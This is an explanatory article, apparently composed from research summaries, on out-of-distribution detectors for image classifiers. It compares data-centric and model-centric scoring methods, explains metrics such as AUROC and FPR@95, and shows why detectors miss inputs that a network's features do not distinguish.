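# Data-centric out-of-distribution detectors and the weaknesses they take from training data

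## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it tested?

A neural-network classifier assigns every input to one class from a fixed list. It has no option for "none of these", so a food-recognition app will label a selfie as a food, and may do so with high confidence. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a second test that runs alongside the classifier and flags inputs that lie outside the range of the training data. The system can then refuse to answer or call in a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the selfie example and a more serious one, a self-driving car that should warn its driver and hand over control when the scene ahead resembles nothing in its training data.

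Statisticians have studied outliers for many decades, but the deep-learning version of the problem is recent. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi and colleagues (2021) credit the name "out-of-distribution detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Unlike most of the older work, it involves a classifier. The known data usually fall into several labelled classes, and the detector has to reject unfamiliar inputs without harming accuracy on the familiar ones.

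### What counts as out of distribution

An input to a classifier is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. For a classifier trained on ordinary photographs of cats, dogs and trucks, another snapshot of a dog is ID. A photograph of a fox is OOD because of a semantic shift, meaning that its class is not among the training labels, so any label the classifier gives it will be wrong. A badly blurred photograph of a dog is OOD because of a covariate shift, meaning that the image looks different but "dog" is still the correct label.

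Most researchers in the field think a detector should not flag the blurred dog. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a widely shared test suite, counts such images as in-distribution because a good classifier should be able to handle them. Yang and colleagues agree for ordinary image recognition but allow exceptions in areas such as medical imaging, where designers may want a system to reject anything that departs from its training conditions. A reported detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of shift the study counted.

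Zhang and colleagues also offer a formal definition, having found none in earlier work. Roughly, a second distribution is OOD relative to the first if, for any share short of 100%, some region holds more than that share of the second distribution and practically none of the first. The distributions cover inputs together with their labels, so a car is OOD for a set of labelled animals. The definition applies to distributions, not to single odd pictures. A hairless cat may look unlike nearly every cat in the training set and still be ID. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, where they distinguish OOD detection from the search for outliers.

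Researchers further divide semantic shifts by difficulty. The fox is near-OOD because it closely resembles one of the training classes, while a scanned page of handwritten digits is far-OOD. The border between the two is a convention. Zhang and colleagues draw it by image content for small datasets, but they found content too ambiguous for ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so there they sorted the OOD sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Far-OOD inputs are therefore easier to detect on ImageNet partly because of how the sets were sorted.

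### From photograph to alarm

Given the fox photograph, the network first does what any classifier does. Its layers turn the pixels into features, a vector of activations at the layer before the output. The last layer turns the features into logits, one raw number per class, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The detector then computes a single number, the score, from the features, logits or probabilities and compares it with a threshold. If a high score means the input is familiar, the detector flags inputs that score below the threshold as out-of-distribution. Some papers flip the sign and flag high scores instead, which is equivalent. A detector that works this way on a trained network, without retraining it, is called a post-hoc detector.

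Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed what is still the standard baseline, the maximum softmax probability. With logits z₁, z₂, z₃, softmax gives class k the probability exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)), and the score is simply the largest of the three. Here it is at work on three pictures, with invented logits and a threshold of 0.70:

| Input | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Probabilities | Score | Alarm? |
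|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (ID) | 1.0, 4.0, 0.0 | 0.05, 0.94, 0.02 | 0.94 | No |
| Fox (near-OOD) | 1.0, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.31, 0.51, 0.19 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Airplane (OOD) | 0.0, 0.5, 4.0 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.95 | 0.95 | No |

The classifier spreads its probability for the fox over several classes, so the detector flags it. The airplane scores higher than the real dog, so the detector accepts it. This can happen if metal panels and wheels separate trucks from pets in the training data, because an airplane has plenty of both. Li and colleagues use a similar case, a cat-dog classifier that confidently labels an airplane, to argue that uncertainty about which known label fits differs from uncertainty about whether any of them does. Conversely, an ordinary photograph containing both a cat and a dog may score low.

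Softmax also distorts confidence because it exponentiates the logits, which turns modest changes in them into large changes in probability. If the other two logits are 1 and 0, raising the top one from 2 to 4 raises the maximum probability from 0.67 to 0.94. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average "confidence" of 91%, which is useless as an estimate of the chance of being right. They defended the baseline because real digits tended to get even higher probabilities, so the ranking was informative even where the probabilities themselves were misleading.

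Many later detectors keep the pipeline but replace the score. Some compute it from the logits without softmax, and others compute it from the features, for instance by measuring how far they are from each training class in Mahalanobis distance, which is scaled by the spread of the data.

### Grading the scores

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector, because if 99% of inputs are ID, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. The two most common measures in the literature are AUROC and FPR@95. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input is scored as more familiar than a randomly chosen OOD input. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, and it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. FPR@95 (the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector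 accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

Two made-up detectors, each tested on 20 ID and five OOD inputs, show how the measures part ways.

| | ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, and seventeen above 0.90 | 0.40, 0.52, 0.58, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.91 | 60% |
| Detector B | 0.80, 0.81 and so on to 0.88 (nine inputs), and eleven above 0.90 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.90 | 0.91 | 20% |

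For detector A, there are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs of one ID and one OOD input. The seventeen high ID scores exceed all five OOD scores, which puts 85 pairs in the right order. The ID score of 0.50 exceeds one OOD score, 0.55 exceeds two and 0.60 exceeds three, so the total is 91 and the AUROC is 0.91. To accept 19 of the 20 ID inputs, the threshold must be 0.55, and three of the five OOD inputs (60%) score above that. Detector B also orders 91 pairs correctly, since its only mistakes involve the nine ID inputs that score below 0.90. But its threshold is 0.81, and only one of the five OOD inputs (20%) scores above that.

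A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many OOD inputs, because AUROC averages over every pair of ID and OOD inputs, and many easy pairs can hide a region where the detector does badly. FPR@95 depends heavily on the lower tail of the ID scores. A few odd-looking ID inputs lower the threshold, and the detector accepts every OOD input that scores above it.

This gap occurs with real detectors. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN, a refinement of the maximum softmax probability that rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the image. They used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Against SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, ODIN had a seemingly respectable AUROC of 0.899. But at the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, it missed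 50.9% of the house numbers. At the same threshold, it missed only 4.3% of the images in another OOD set, Tiny ImageNet, even though most researchers would call SVHN, not Tiny ImageNet, far-OOD.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues raise a second complaint, that AUROC doesn't measure how far apart the ID and OOD scores are. If every ID input scores above 0.501 and every OOD input scores below 0.499, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but a detector whose threshold is slightly misplaced can misclassify many inputs.

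They also point out that FPR@95 has two meanings. Some papers treat ID inputs as the "positive" class, which gives the definition above. Others, including Zhang and colleagues, treat OOD inputs as positive, so FPR@95 becomes the share of ID inputs falsely rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. To catch all five OOD inputs, Detector A falsely rejects three of the 20 ID inputs (15%) and Detector B rejects nine (45%), so Detector A is better under this convention but worse under the first. Treating ID inputs as positive has a practical advantage, because an operator can set the threshold from ID data alone, before any OOD inputs have appeared.

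Neither measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are. If Detector A is run on 10,000 images, of which 100 are OOD, it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 495, so roughly one flagged image in thirteen is OOD. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test set.

### How the usual benchmark is built

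The standard test uses one labelled dataset as ID and several others as OOD. Researchers train the classifier on the ID training images, run the detector on held-out ID images and on the OOD sets, and report the measures for each pairing. In the suite by Zhang and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier is tested with CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD, and with digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD. The ID and OOD classes must not overlap, so the suite leaves out 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that share content with CIFAR. It also reserves separate OOD images for tuning. Several earlier studies had tuned their detectors on the same OOD images they used for testing, which inflated the results.

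Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods and found that none was consistently best. ASH, a post-hoc method that modifies the network's activations before scoring, reached an average AUROC of 0.957 on the far-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, compared with 0.852 for the maximum softmax probability, an older baseline. On the CIFAR-10 far-OOD sets, ASH scored only 0.785, while the baseline scored 0.907. A score on a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will do elsewhere.

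This test procedure has weaknesses. OOD sets assembled in bulk tend to contain stray ID images, and a detector that correctly accepts one is marked wrong. Images from another source may differ in camera, cropping or compression as well as in content, so a detector can score well by detecting the difference in source. Most benchmarks also leave out covariate-shifted ID images, such as blurred photos of dogs when dogs are an ID class, so they don't penalize a detector that rejects all such images.

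Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, avoided the difference in source by looking for OOD images inside ImageNet itself. An earlier relabelling effort had assigned none of the 1,000 classes to 2,597 of the 50,000 validation images. Annotators reviewed these and kept the 655 whose contents they could definitely name as something outside the label set. One example is a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray. The team then ran 21 post-hoc detectors on a strong classifier, EVA02-L. At the 95% threshold, the best detector accepted 65.0% of the new images (its FPR@95), compared with 16.9% for NINCO, an earlier hand-checked set, and 48.2% for IN1k-OOD, the hardest of the older sets. Yet the best AUROC on IN1k-OOD was nearly the same as on the new images (0.833 against 0.842), though the team picked the best detector separately for each figure.

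The 65% needs careful interpretation because ImageNet's human checkers had already missed all of these images, which means the set was selected for lookalikes. Typical OOD inputs would probably be easier to detect. However, near-OOD tests are meant to use lookalikes, and the detectors that do well on the popular benchmarks mostly fail on them.

Research has since expanded beyond this recipe. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys work on text, audio, graphs, medical images and driving, and groups methods by whether they change how a network is trained, use a trained network as it is, or build on a large pretrained model. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models such as CLIP, which match images to text, have changed the field's definitions, problem settings and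 benchmarks. A user of such a model can define the ID classes by typing a list of names. An image of a fox is then OOD because "fox" is not on the list, even if the model's pretraining data contained thousands of foxes.

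## What makes a detector data-centric or model-centric?

A data-centric detector gets its decision rule from training examples or from statistics computed on them, while a model-centric detector computes its score from the network's weights and internal computation, without reference examples. Suppose an engineer has a trained classifier for cats, dogs and trucks, but the company that trained it has deleted the photographs and kept no statistics on them. She can still compute the maximum softmax probability for a new image, because that requires only the network's outputs. She can't measure how far the image lies from the average of the training dogs, because the company didn't save that average.

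The split between data-centric and model-centric detectors is visible in pytorch-ood, a Python library of OOD detectors. Every detector in the library has a function for fitting it to a dataset, but according to the documentation, only some methods require fitting. The dataset is usually the training set.

### Other uses of the words

These are working definitions, because the field has no settled names for the two kinds of detector and the closest existing terms divide them differently. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) calls a monitor "data-based" if its developers build it from the network's own training data. It contrasts this with a rule-based monitor, which checks a safety property that a person wrote down, such as that a vehicle can stop before it reaches an obstacle. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches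 for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses "data-driven monitors" in much the same sense. The 2021 paper counts softmax-confidence detectors as data-based, because it separates monitors only from human-written rules and has no category for detectors that use the network alone.

In *Data-SUITE*, Seedat, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) call a method "model-centric" if it estimates how uncertain a model's prediction is, and "data-centric" if it estimates how unusual the input's own values are, without reference to any predictive model. But they look for unusual inputs inside the training distribution. Their definition of "data-centric" is also stricter, because it would exclude a detector that measures distances between a classifier's features.

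More often, "data-centric" describes work that improves a system by improving its data. *A Data-Centric Approach for Improving Adversarial Training* (Azizmalayeri, 2023) uses the maximum softmax probability to find hard training images and removes them. It is data-centric in this sense, though its score needs no reference examples. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) applies the word to methods that corrupt or generate images for use as artificial outliers.

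*GOODAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) calls its detector data-centric although it uses no training data. The detector learns a mask over each test graph (a network of linked nodes) and leaves the classifier unchanged, so "data-centric" here means changing the input instead of the model. GOODAT is not data-centric under the working definition.

### Distance to the training classes

The main data-centric designs are easiest to compare on a small example. A network has only two features and five training dogs, at (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3), (4, 5) and (5, 4), so the two features tend to rise together. The network labels two new images "dog", but one is a dog at (4.5, 4.5) and the other is a fox at (1.5, 4.5). Each lies 2.12 from the average training dog at (3, 3), so this distance can't separate them. The fox still doesn't fit the training pattern, because its first feature is low while its second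 is high.

Mahalanobis distance picks up this kind of mismatch. To build the detector, an engineer runs every training image through the network and records the features. She averages them within each class to get the class means μ_c. She then subtracts from each feature vector the mean of its own class, pools the results across classes, and computes one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For a new image with features h, the squared distance to class c is

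M²_c = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

and the detector scores the image by its distance to the nearest class.

Among the five dogs, each feature has variance 2 and the covariance between them is 1.6. If the cats and trucks scatter the same way around their own distant means, the pooled covariance matrix has the same values. The squared distance is then 1.25 for the new dog and 11.25 for the fox. Dividing by the covariance stretches distances in directions where the training images vary little and shrinks them where the images vary a lot.

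*Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) traces this detector to Lee and colleagues (2018). The classes share one covariance matrix because ImageNet-1K has only about 1,300 training images per class, too few to give each class its own invertible matrix when the network has 2,048 features. The engineer stores the shared matrix's roughly 2.1 million distinct entries and the 1,000 class means (about two million numbers), and then no longer needs the training images.

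### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour detector stores the training features themselves instead of their averages. In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024), the score is the distance from the new image's features to the k-th nearest stored vector. With k = 2, the new dog scores 0.71 and the fox 2.55. The software company Cleanlab instead averages the distances to the k nearest neighbours, which gives 0.71 and 2.34. Cleanlab reports in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Embeddings or Predictions* that its method is effective on images and not very sensitive to the choice of k.

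A nearest-neighbour detector assumes nothing about the shape of a class and doesn't need class labels. If the dogs form two separate clumps, such as puppies and adults, a Mahalanobis detector may place their mean in the empty space between them and treat an image there as a typical dog. A nearest-neighbour detector would find no stored dogs near that image. However, it has to keep the training features in memory. For the full ImageNet-1K training set, at 2,048 features per image, that is about 2.6 billion numbers, or roughly ten gigabytes at the usual precision, though an engineer can store only a sample.

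### Boxes and intervals

Researchers in software verification instead recorded the range of activations that the training images produce. Their monitors compare an input only with the class that the network predicts, so if the network calls a fox a dog, the monitor checks whether the fox's activations fall within the range recorded for dogs.

*Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues) summarises the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues. The builder collects each class's activation vectors at one layer, groups them into clusters, and draws a box around each cluster. Each box runs from the lowest to the highest value recorded for each neuron in that cluster, so the monitor stores two numbers per neuron per box. The monitor raises an alarm if a new input's activations fall outside every box for its predicted class.

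The number of clusters affects which inputs the detector flags. A single box around the five dogs runs from 1 to 5 on both features, so it includes the fox at (1.5, 4.5). With one box for the two lowest dogs, one for the middle dog and one for the two highest, the fox falls outside all three, while the new dog at (4.5, 4.5) is inside the highest. However, tight boxes can cause false alarms for real dogs, such as one at (2.1, 1.5), just past the edge of the lowest box. To reduce these, the builder can enlarge the boxes by a chosen factor.

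In the same paper, Hashemi and colleagues propose the Gaussian monitor, which stores the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron's activations for each class, instead of the extremes. At run time, each neuron votes to accept the input if its activation lies within about two standard deviations of the mean for the predicted class. The monitor raises an alarm if the votes fall below a threshold. A single unusual training image can greatly enlarge a box, but it barely changes a mean taken over many images.

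The vote threshold is necessary because the neurons rarely all accept a familiar input. If 40 neurons each accept 95% of familiar inputs, and do so independently, only 13% of those inputs get all 40 votes. The typical one gets 38. The choice of layer also affects detection. On handwritten digits, the Gaussian monitor detected 44.6% of the OOD inputs when applied only to the fifth layer and 73.5% when applied only to the eighth.

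The 95% figure comes from the bell curve, and Hashemi and colleagues found that some neurons fit that curve well and others less so. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) objects to assuming the curve arbitrarily and recommends Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance and guarantees that at least 1 − 1/k² of the values lie within k standard deviations of the mean. Two standard deviations then guarantee only 75%. Guaranteeing 95% takes about 4.5, which makes the interval more than twice as wide, so more unfamiliar inputs can pass.

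A Gaussian monitor also checks each neuron separately. On the toy data, it accepts values between 0.17 and 5.83 on each feature, so the fox falls within range for both neurons. The 2024 follow-up by Hashemi and colleagues measured how much this weakens detection. The team monitored the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network and set each threshold so that 90% of the correctly classified ID images passed. Separate intervals caught 5.2% of the ID images that the network got wrong. Splitting each class into three clusters beforehand raised that to 21.7%. A version with Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the neurons vary together, caught 24.2% without clustering. Misclassified ID images are not OOD, so these figures are weak evidence about inputs like the fox, but they show that the relations between neurons carry information that the separate ranges lose.

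### Density models of the inputs

A detector can also work without the classifier. It flags new inputs that have a low density under a probability density p(x) fitted to the raw training inputs. The Mahalanobis detector is closely related, because the logarithm of a Gaussian density is −½M² plus a constant, but it models the density of the network's features instead of raw inputs such as pixels or table columns.

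Data-SUITE, by Seedat and colleagues, generates extra synthetic rows using a copula, a function that describes how several variables depend on one another separately from how each one varies. In a table of patients, the builder estimates the spread of ages and the spread of blood pressures, then uses the copula to model how the two go together. An ordinary age and an ordinary blood pressure can still be an unusual combination. A second stage learns to reconstruct each value in a row from a compressed summary of the row, and Data-SUITE flags values that fall outside an interval based on the usual reconstruction errors.

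Once someone has fitted the copula, the original rows are no longer needed, which helps if a hospital can't share them. Copulas may not suit data with very many dimensions, such as images. For these, Dario and colleagues point to autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then try to reconstruct it. The builder trains one on familiar images and treats a large reconstruction error as a warning. The detector then stores the weights of this second network.

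Without class labels, the variation in the training set determines what counts as out-of-distribution (OOD). *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) illustrates this with geometric shapes. A pentagon at a new angle is OOD for one training set, but a pentagon is in-distribution for another set whose shapes vary.

### Scores without reference statistics

The maximum softmax probability fits no means, ranges or densities. Neither does the energy score, which Jelenić and colleagues credit to Liu and colleagues (2020), who proposed it as a remedy for overconfident probabilities. For logits z₁ to z_K, the energy is

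E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Lower energy means a more familiar input. Here are the three pictures from the earlier softmax example, with a fourth that contains both a cat and a dog:

| Input | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Maximum softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (ID) | 1.0, 4.0, 0.0 | 0.94 | −4.07 |
| Fox (near-OOD) | 1.0, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.51 | −2.18 |
| Airplane (OOD) | 0.0, 0.5, 4.0 | 0.95 | −4.05 |
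| Cat and dog together | 4.0, 4.0, 0.0 | 0.50 | −4.70 |

Softmax gives the picture of two pets the lowest score of the four, because the two classes split the probability. Energy rates it the most familiar, because strong evidence for either class lowers the energy. Energy also depends on the overall level of the logits, so adding 10 to each of the fox's logits would lower its energy from −2.18 to −12.18 without changing its probabilities. The airplane remains a problem under both scores. Its energy is −4.05 and the real dog's is −4.07, which is too close for any practical threshold to separate them.

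Yet an energy of −2.18 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the energies that the same network gives familiar inputs, and these differ from one network to the next. The operator normally sets the cut-off using held-out ID images, so the scoring formula comes from the network and the cut-off comes from data. Softmax and energy detectors are therefore partly data-centric, but they are much closer to model-centric because a single cut-off carries far less information about the training distribution than a million stored feature vectors.

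Begon and Geurts, in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, try to do without even the cut-off data. Their indicators are meant for a network that is already in use and whose training set is no longer accessible. The indicators rely on numbers already stored in the network and on how it should behave on a normal input, for instance by predicting with high confidence. They add that users can tune the combined indicator once samples become available.

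### Access to the network

Practical constraints suggest another way to sort detectors. Many developers download a network from a public library that says little about its training, so a detector that needs the training set is no use to them. Jelenić and colleagues, who designed a detector called BLOOD for this situation, divide methods by the resources they require:

- Black-box methods need only the network's inputs and outputs. The maximum softmax probability and energy belong here.
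- White-box methods also need its weights and architecture. BLOOD is one, since it examines how smoothly the network transforms an input from layer to layer. ASH, which prunes the activations, is another.
- Open-box methods need the training process, the training data, or separate data for fitting or validation. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors belong here, and so does outlier exposure, which trains the network on chosen outliers.

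This division resembles the data-centric/model-centric one but uses a different criterion. A density model of the inputs is fully data-centric and doesn't use the classifier, but it is still open-box because it needs training data. An ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained networks, is also open-box because a developer has to train every network. It is model-centric, however, because its score comes from the networks' outputs and needs no stored examples.

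The black-box label also doesn't quite fit energy, which is computed from the logits. If a commercial product returns only probabilities, its users can't compute the energy, because softmax discards the overall level of the logits. The scheme also doesn't count the ID data used to set a threshold. This doesn't affect the BLOOD experiments, which use AUROC and so need no threshold, but anyone who wants to flag individual inputs as OOD has to set one.

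### A difference of degree

A network's weights come from the training data too, so a detector that uses only the weights still depends on that data indirectly. The Mahalanobis formula shows how much the weights can retain. Multiplied out, it becomes

M²_c = hᵀΣ⁻¹h − 2(μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c)

If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution around μ_c with the shared covariance Σ, and the classes are equally common, an ideal classifier can use the expression in brackets as its logit for class c. Its last layer then holds the class means and the covariance in a combined form. The logits leave out the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h, which is the same for every class and so doesn't affect which class wins. In the toy example, this term is 11.25 for the new dog and 16.25 for the fox, and the logits are 5.0 and 2.5. The data-centric detector uses the training features to compute this term, which the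 classifier had no need to learn. Real networks fit these assumptions only roughly, so their logits preserve less than those of the ideal classifier.

Some detectors get training statistics from the network itself. *Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dong and colleagues, 2022) compares the average activations that new inputs produce with those of the training data. An engineer can compute the training averages from the dataset or read them from the network's batch-normalisation layers, which keep running averages of activations during training. The same comparison therefore looks data-centric when the averages come from the dataset and model-centric when they come from the network. Chen, Qu and colleagues (2023) start with a fixed network and no natural images, synthesise "image impressions" from the network, and use these to recover feature statistics for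 each class.

Other detectors take very little from the training data. ReAct, as Jelenić and colleagues describe it, caps a network's activations at the 90th percentile of the activations in the training data, so it computes only one number from the whole training set. ASH removes the smallest activations for each input image and rescales the rest, using no training statistics. Many detectors also depend on data through tuning. Zhang and colleagues note that they have adjustable settings, which developers usually choose with validation data.

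The table lists what each design needs beyond the trained network. "Held-out ID inputs" are familiar examples that the builder did not use to fit the detector.

| Method | Data needed to build it | Data needed to set the threshold | Access to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Labelled training set, for class means and shared covariance | Held-out ID inputs | Features |
| Nearest neighbours | Training set, labels optional | Held-out ID inputs | Features |
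| Box monitor | Labelled training set, for activation ranges | Held-out ID inputs, to choose how far to enlarge the boxes | Activations and predicted class |
| Gaussian monitor | Labelled training set, for each neuron's mean and deviation | Held-out ID inputs, to set the number of votes | Activations and predicted class |
| Density model of the inputs | Raw training inputs | Held-out ID inputs | None |
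| ReAct | Training activations, for one percentile | Held-out ID inputs | Activations and last layer |
| Maximum softmax probability | None | Held-out ID inputs | Probabilities |
| Energy | None | Held-out ID inputs | Logits |
| BLOOD | None | Held-out ID inputs | Weights and all layers |
| Sample-free indicators | None | None at first; samples can tune them later | Weights and activations |

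## Why does a detector fitted to training data miss what the network misses?

A detector that scores a network's features can pick up only the differences between inputs that those features preserve. Let h(x) be the features that the network computes from an input x. If an OOD input x′ has the same features as a familiar input x, then any score s computed from the features is the same for both, s(h(x′)) = s(h(x)), and a detector that accepts x also accepts x′. This holds whether s is a Mahalanobis distance, a nearest-neighbour distance, an energy or a softmax probability. Fitting the detector to more training images doesn't help, because it changes s but not h. The classifier also computes its logits from h(x), so it gives x′ the same label as x, with the same confidence.

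Networks lose such differences because training rewards only features that help to separate the known classes. Suppose a cat-dog classifier starts from two measurements of each picture: the length of the snout and how metallic the surface looks. Within each class both measurements have a variance of 1 and vary independently. The average cat lies at (−5, 0) and the average dog at (5, 0). If the measurements follow bell curves and the classes are equally common, the probability that a picture at (x₁, x₂) shows a dog is

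1 / (1 + exp(−10x₁))

The formula no longer contains the metal measurement x₂. A network can ignore x₂ without losing accuracy, so suppose this one does.

Now the network receives an airplane with a long pointed nose, at (5.5, 10). The table gives the squared distances of this airplane and two dogs to their nearest class means. Each threshold accepts 95% of ordinary cats and dogs.

| Input | Position | Squared distance, snout only (threshold 3.84) | Squared distance, both measurements (threshold 5.99) |
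|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | (5.5, 0) | 0.25, accepted | 0.25, accepted |
| Airplane | (5.5, 10) | 0.25, accepted | 100.25, flagged |
| Dog in a wide-angle close-up | (8, 0) | 9, flagged | 9, flagged |

The airplane is indistinguishable from an ordinary dog on the feature that the network kept, though any sensible threshold would reject it if the detector used both measurements. The detector makes the opposite error on the close-up. The lens has stretched the dog's snout, which moves the picture further from the cats and makes the classifier more confident in the label "dog", which is still right. The detector flags the picture anyway because distance from the class mean measures how unusual a feature is, and a picture with an unusual feature can still be labeled correctly.

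Real networks rarely discard unneeded information this completely. Training doesn't penalize surplus features, so some of the metal measurement may survive by accident, and if trucks were a third class, the network would need it. Earlier layers and the pixels themselves also hold information that the last features lack. How much information reaches the last features therefore has to be measured by experiment.

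### What real features preserve

In a small experiment much like the toy example, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It reached 95% accuracy. They then tested it on dogs. The training task had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

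A network can separate three classes without learning much, so Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with four networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each network, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that separates ID from OOD features using labelled examples of both, which no ordinary detector has. Even the oracle couldn't cleanly separate the ID images from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other ImageNet categories. Li and colleagues call the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 an irreducible error for every feature-based method. The test doesn't establish that, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary. If the OOD features lie in a pocket between several ID classes, a distance-based detector might separate them even though a linear classifier can't. The gap is better read as an estimate of how much information the features have lost.

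A detector can also miss an OOD input even when the network keeps the feature that distinguishes it, because variation in unrelated features hides the difference. Suppose a network keeps 100 independent features with unit variance, and an OOD input is ordinary on 99 of them but four standard deviations from the mean on the last. Its squared distance from the mean on that feature alone is 16, well above the 95% threshold of 3.84. Its squared distance across all 100 features is typically about 115, below the 95% threshold of 124, so the detector misses about three in four such inputs.

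Li and colleagues measured this effect on the ImageNet networks. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, on ID and OOD features together. They then computed the Mahalanobis distance on only the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the best result. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the ordinary Mahalanobis detector and the oracle.

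This gain isn't available in practice, because choosing the directions required OOD examples. The best directions also depend on the OOD data. On one of the transformers, the 32 directions that worked best for detecting ImageNet-OOD made the detector markedly worse on textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, two refinements designed to discount irrelevant directions using ID data alone, brought little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD for the transformers.

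### Directions that the last layer discards

Scores computed from the logits lose further information. Suppose the toy network had kept both measurements as features but its last layer used only the snout. Mahalanobis distance would now flag the airplane, with a score of 100.25, but the energy score would still be the same as for an ordinary dog.

*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues) works out when this happens. Apart from constant offsets, the last layer multiplies the features h by a matrix of weights to get the logits, z = Wᵀh. The vectors that Wᵀ maps to zero make up its null space. If an OOD image's features differ from a familiar image's by one of these vectors, the two images have the same logits and therefore the same energy. In a network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the null space has at least 1,048 dimensions, more than half of those in the feature space, and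 the features can move any distance within it without changing the energy.

Some directions outside the null space also change the energy very little. The logits are least sensitive along the direction for the smallest nonzero singular value of W, σ_min. Moving the features a distance d in that direction changes the logit vector by only d·σ_min. If σ_min is 0.01, an input whose features are ten units from those of a familiar input can have an energy within 0.1 of the familiar input's energy.

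Isaac-Medina and colleagues propose two fixes. One adds a linear layer before the last layer to reduce the number of feature dimensions. The other adds a training penalty that grows as σ_min shrinks. (They also tried penalising the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest.) They applied these fixes to energy-based detectors that already train on artificial outliers. The FPR@95 fell from 33.66% to 28.22% on CIFAR-10, and from 39.33% to 36.50% on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

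The extra layer helps, but most of the missed inputs are still missed. A linear map from 2,048 features to 100 must discard at least 1,948 directions. The last layer's null space therefore shrinks, but the blind directions reappear one layer earlier unless retraining also changes what the network puts there.

### Uncertainty about the label

A detector can also give a familiar image a low score because its label is uncertain, as when softmax scored the picture of a cat and a dog together lower than the fox. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from more than one class, and Li and colleagues identified these using earlier human annotations. The networks' confidence was much lower on these photographs than on other ID images. When the multi-label photographs were the only ID images, logit-based detectors separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A threshold low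 enough to accept these photographs also accepts a large share of the OOD images.

Confident mistakes on OOD inputs are just as common. A small network that had learned to separate cars from trucks labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks. On ImageNet networks, every logit-based method performed near chance on the "striped" images in a texture set. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%.

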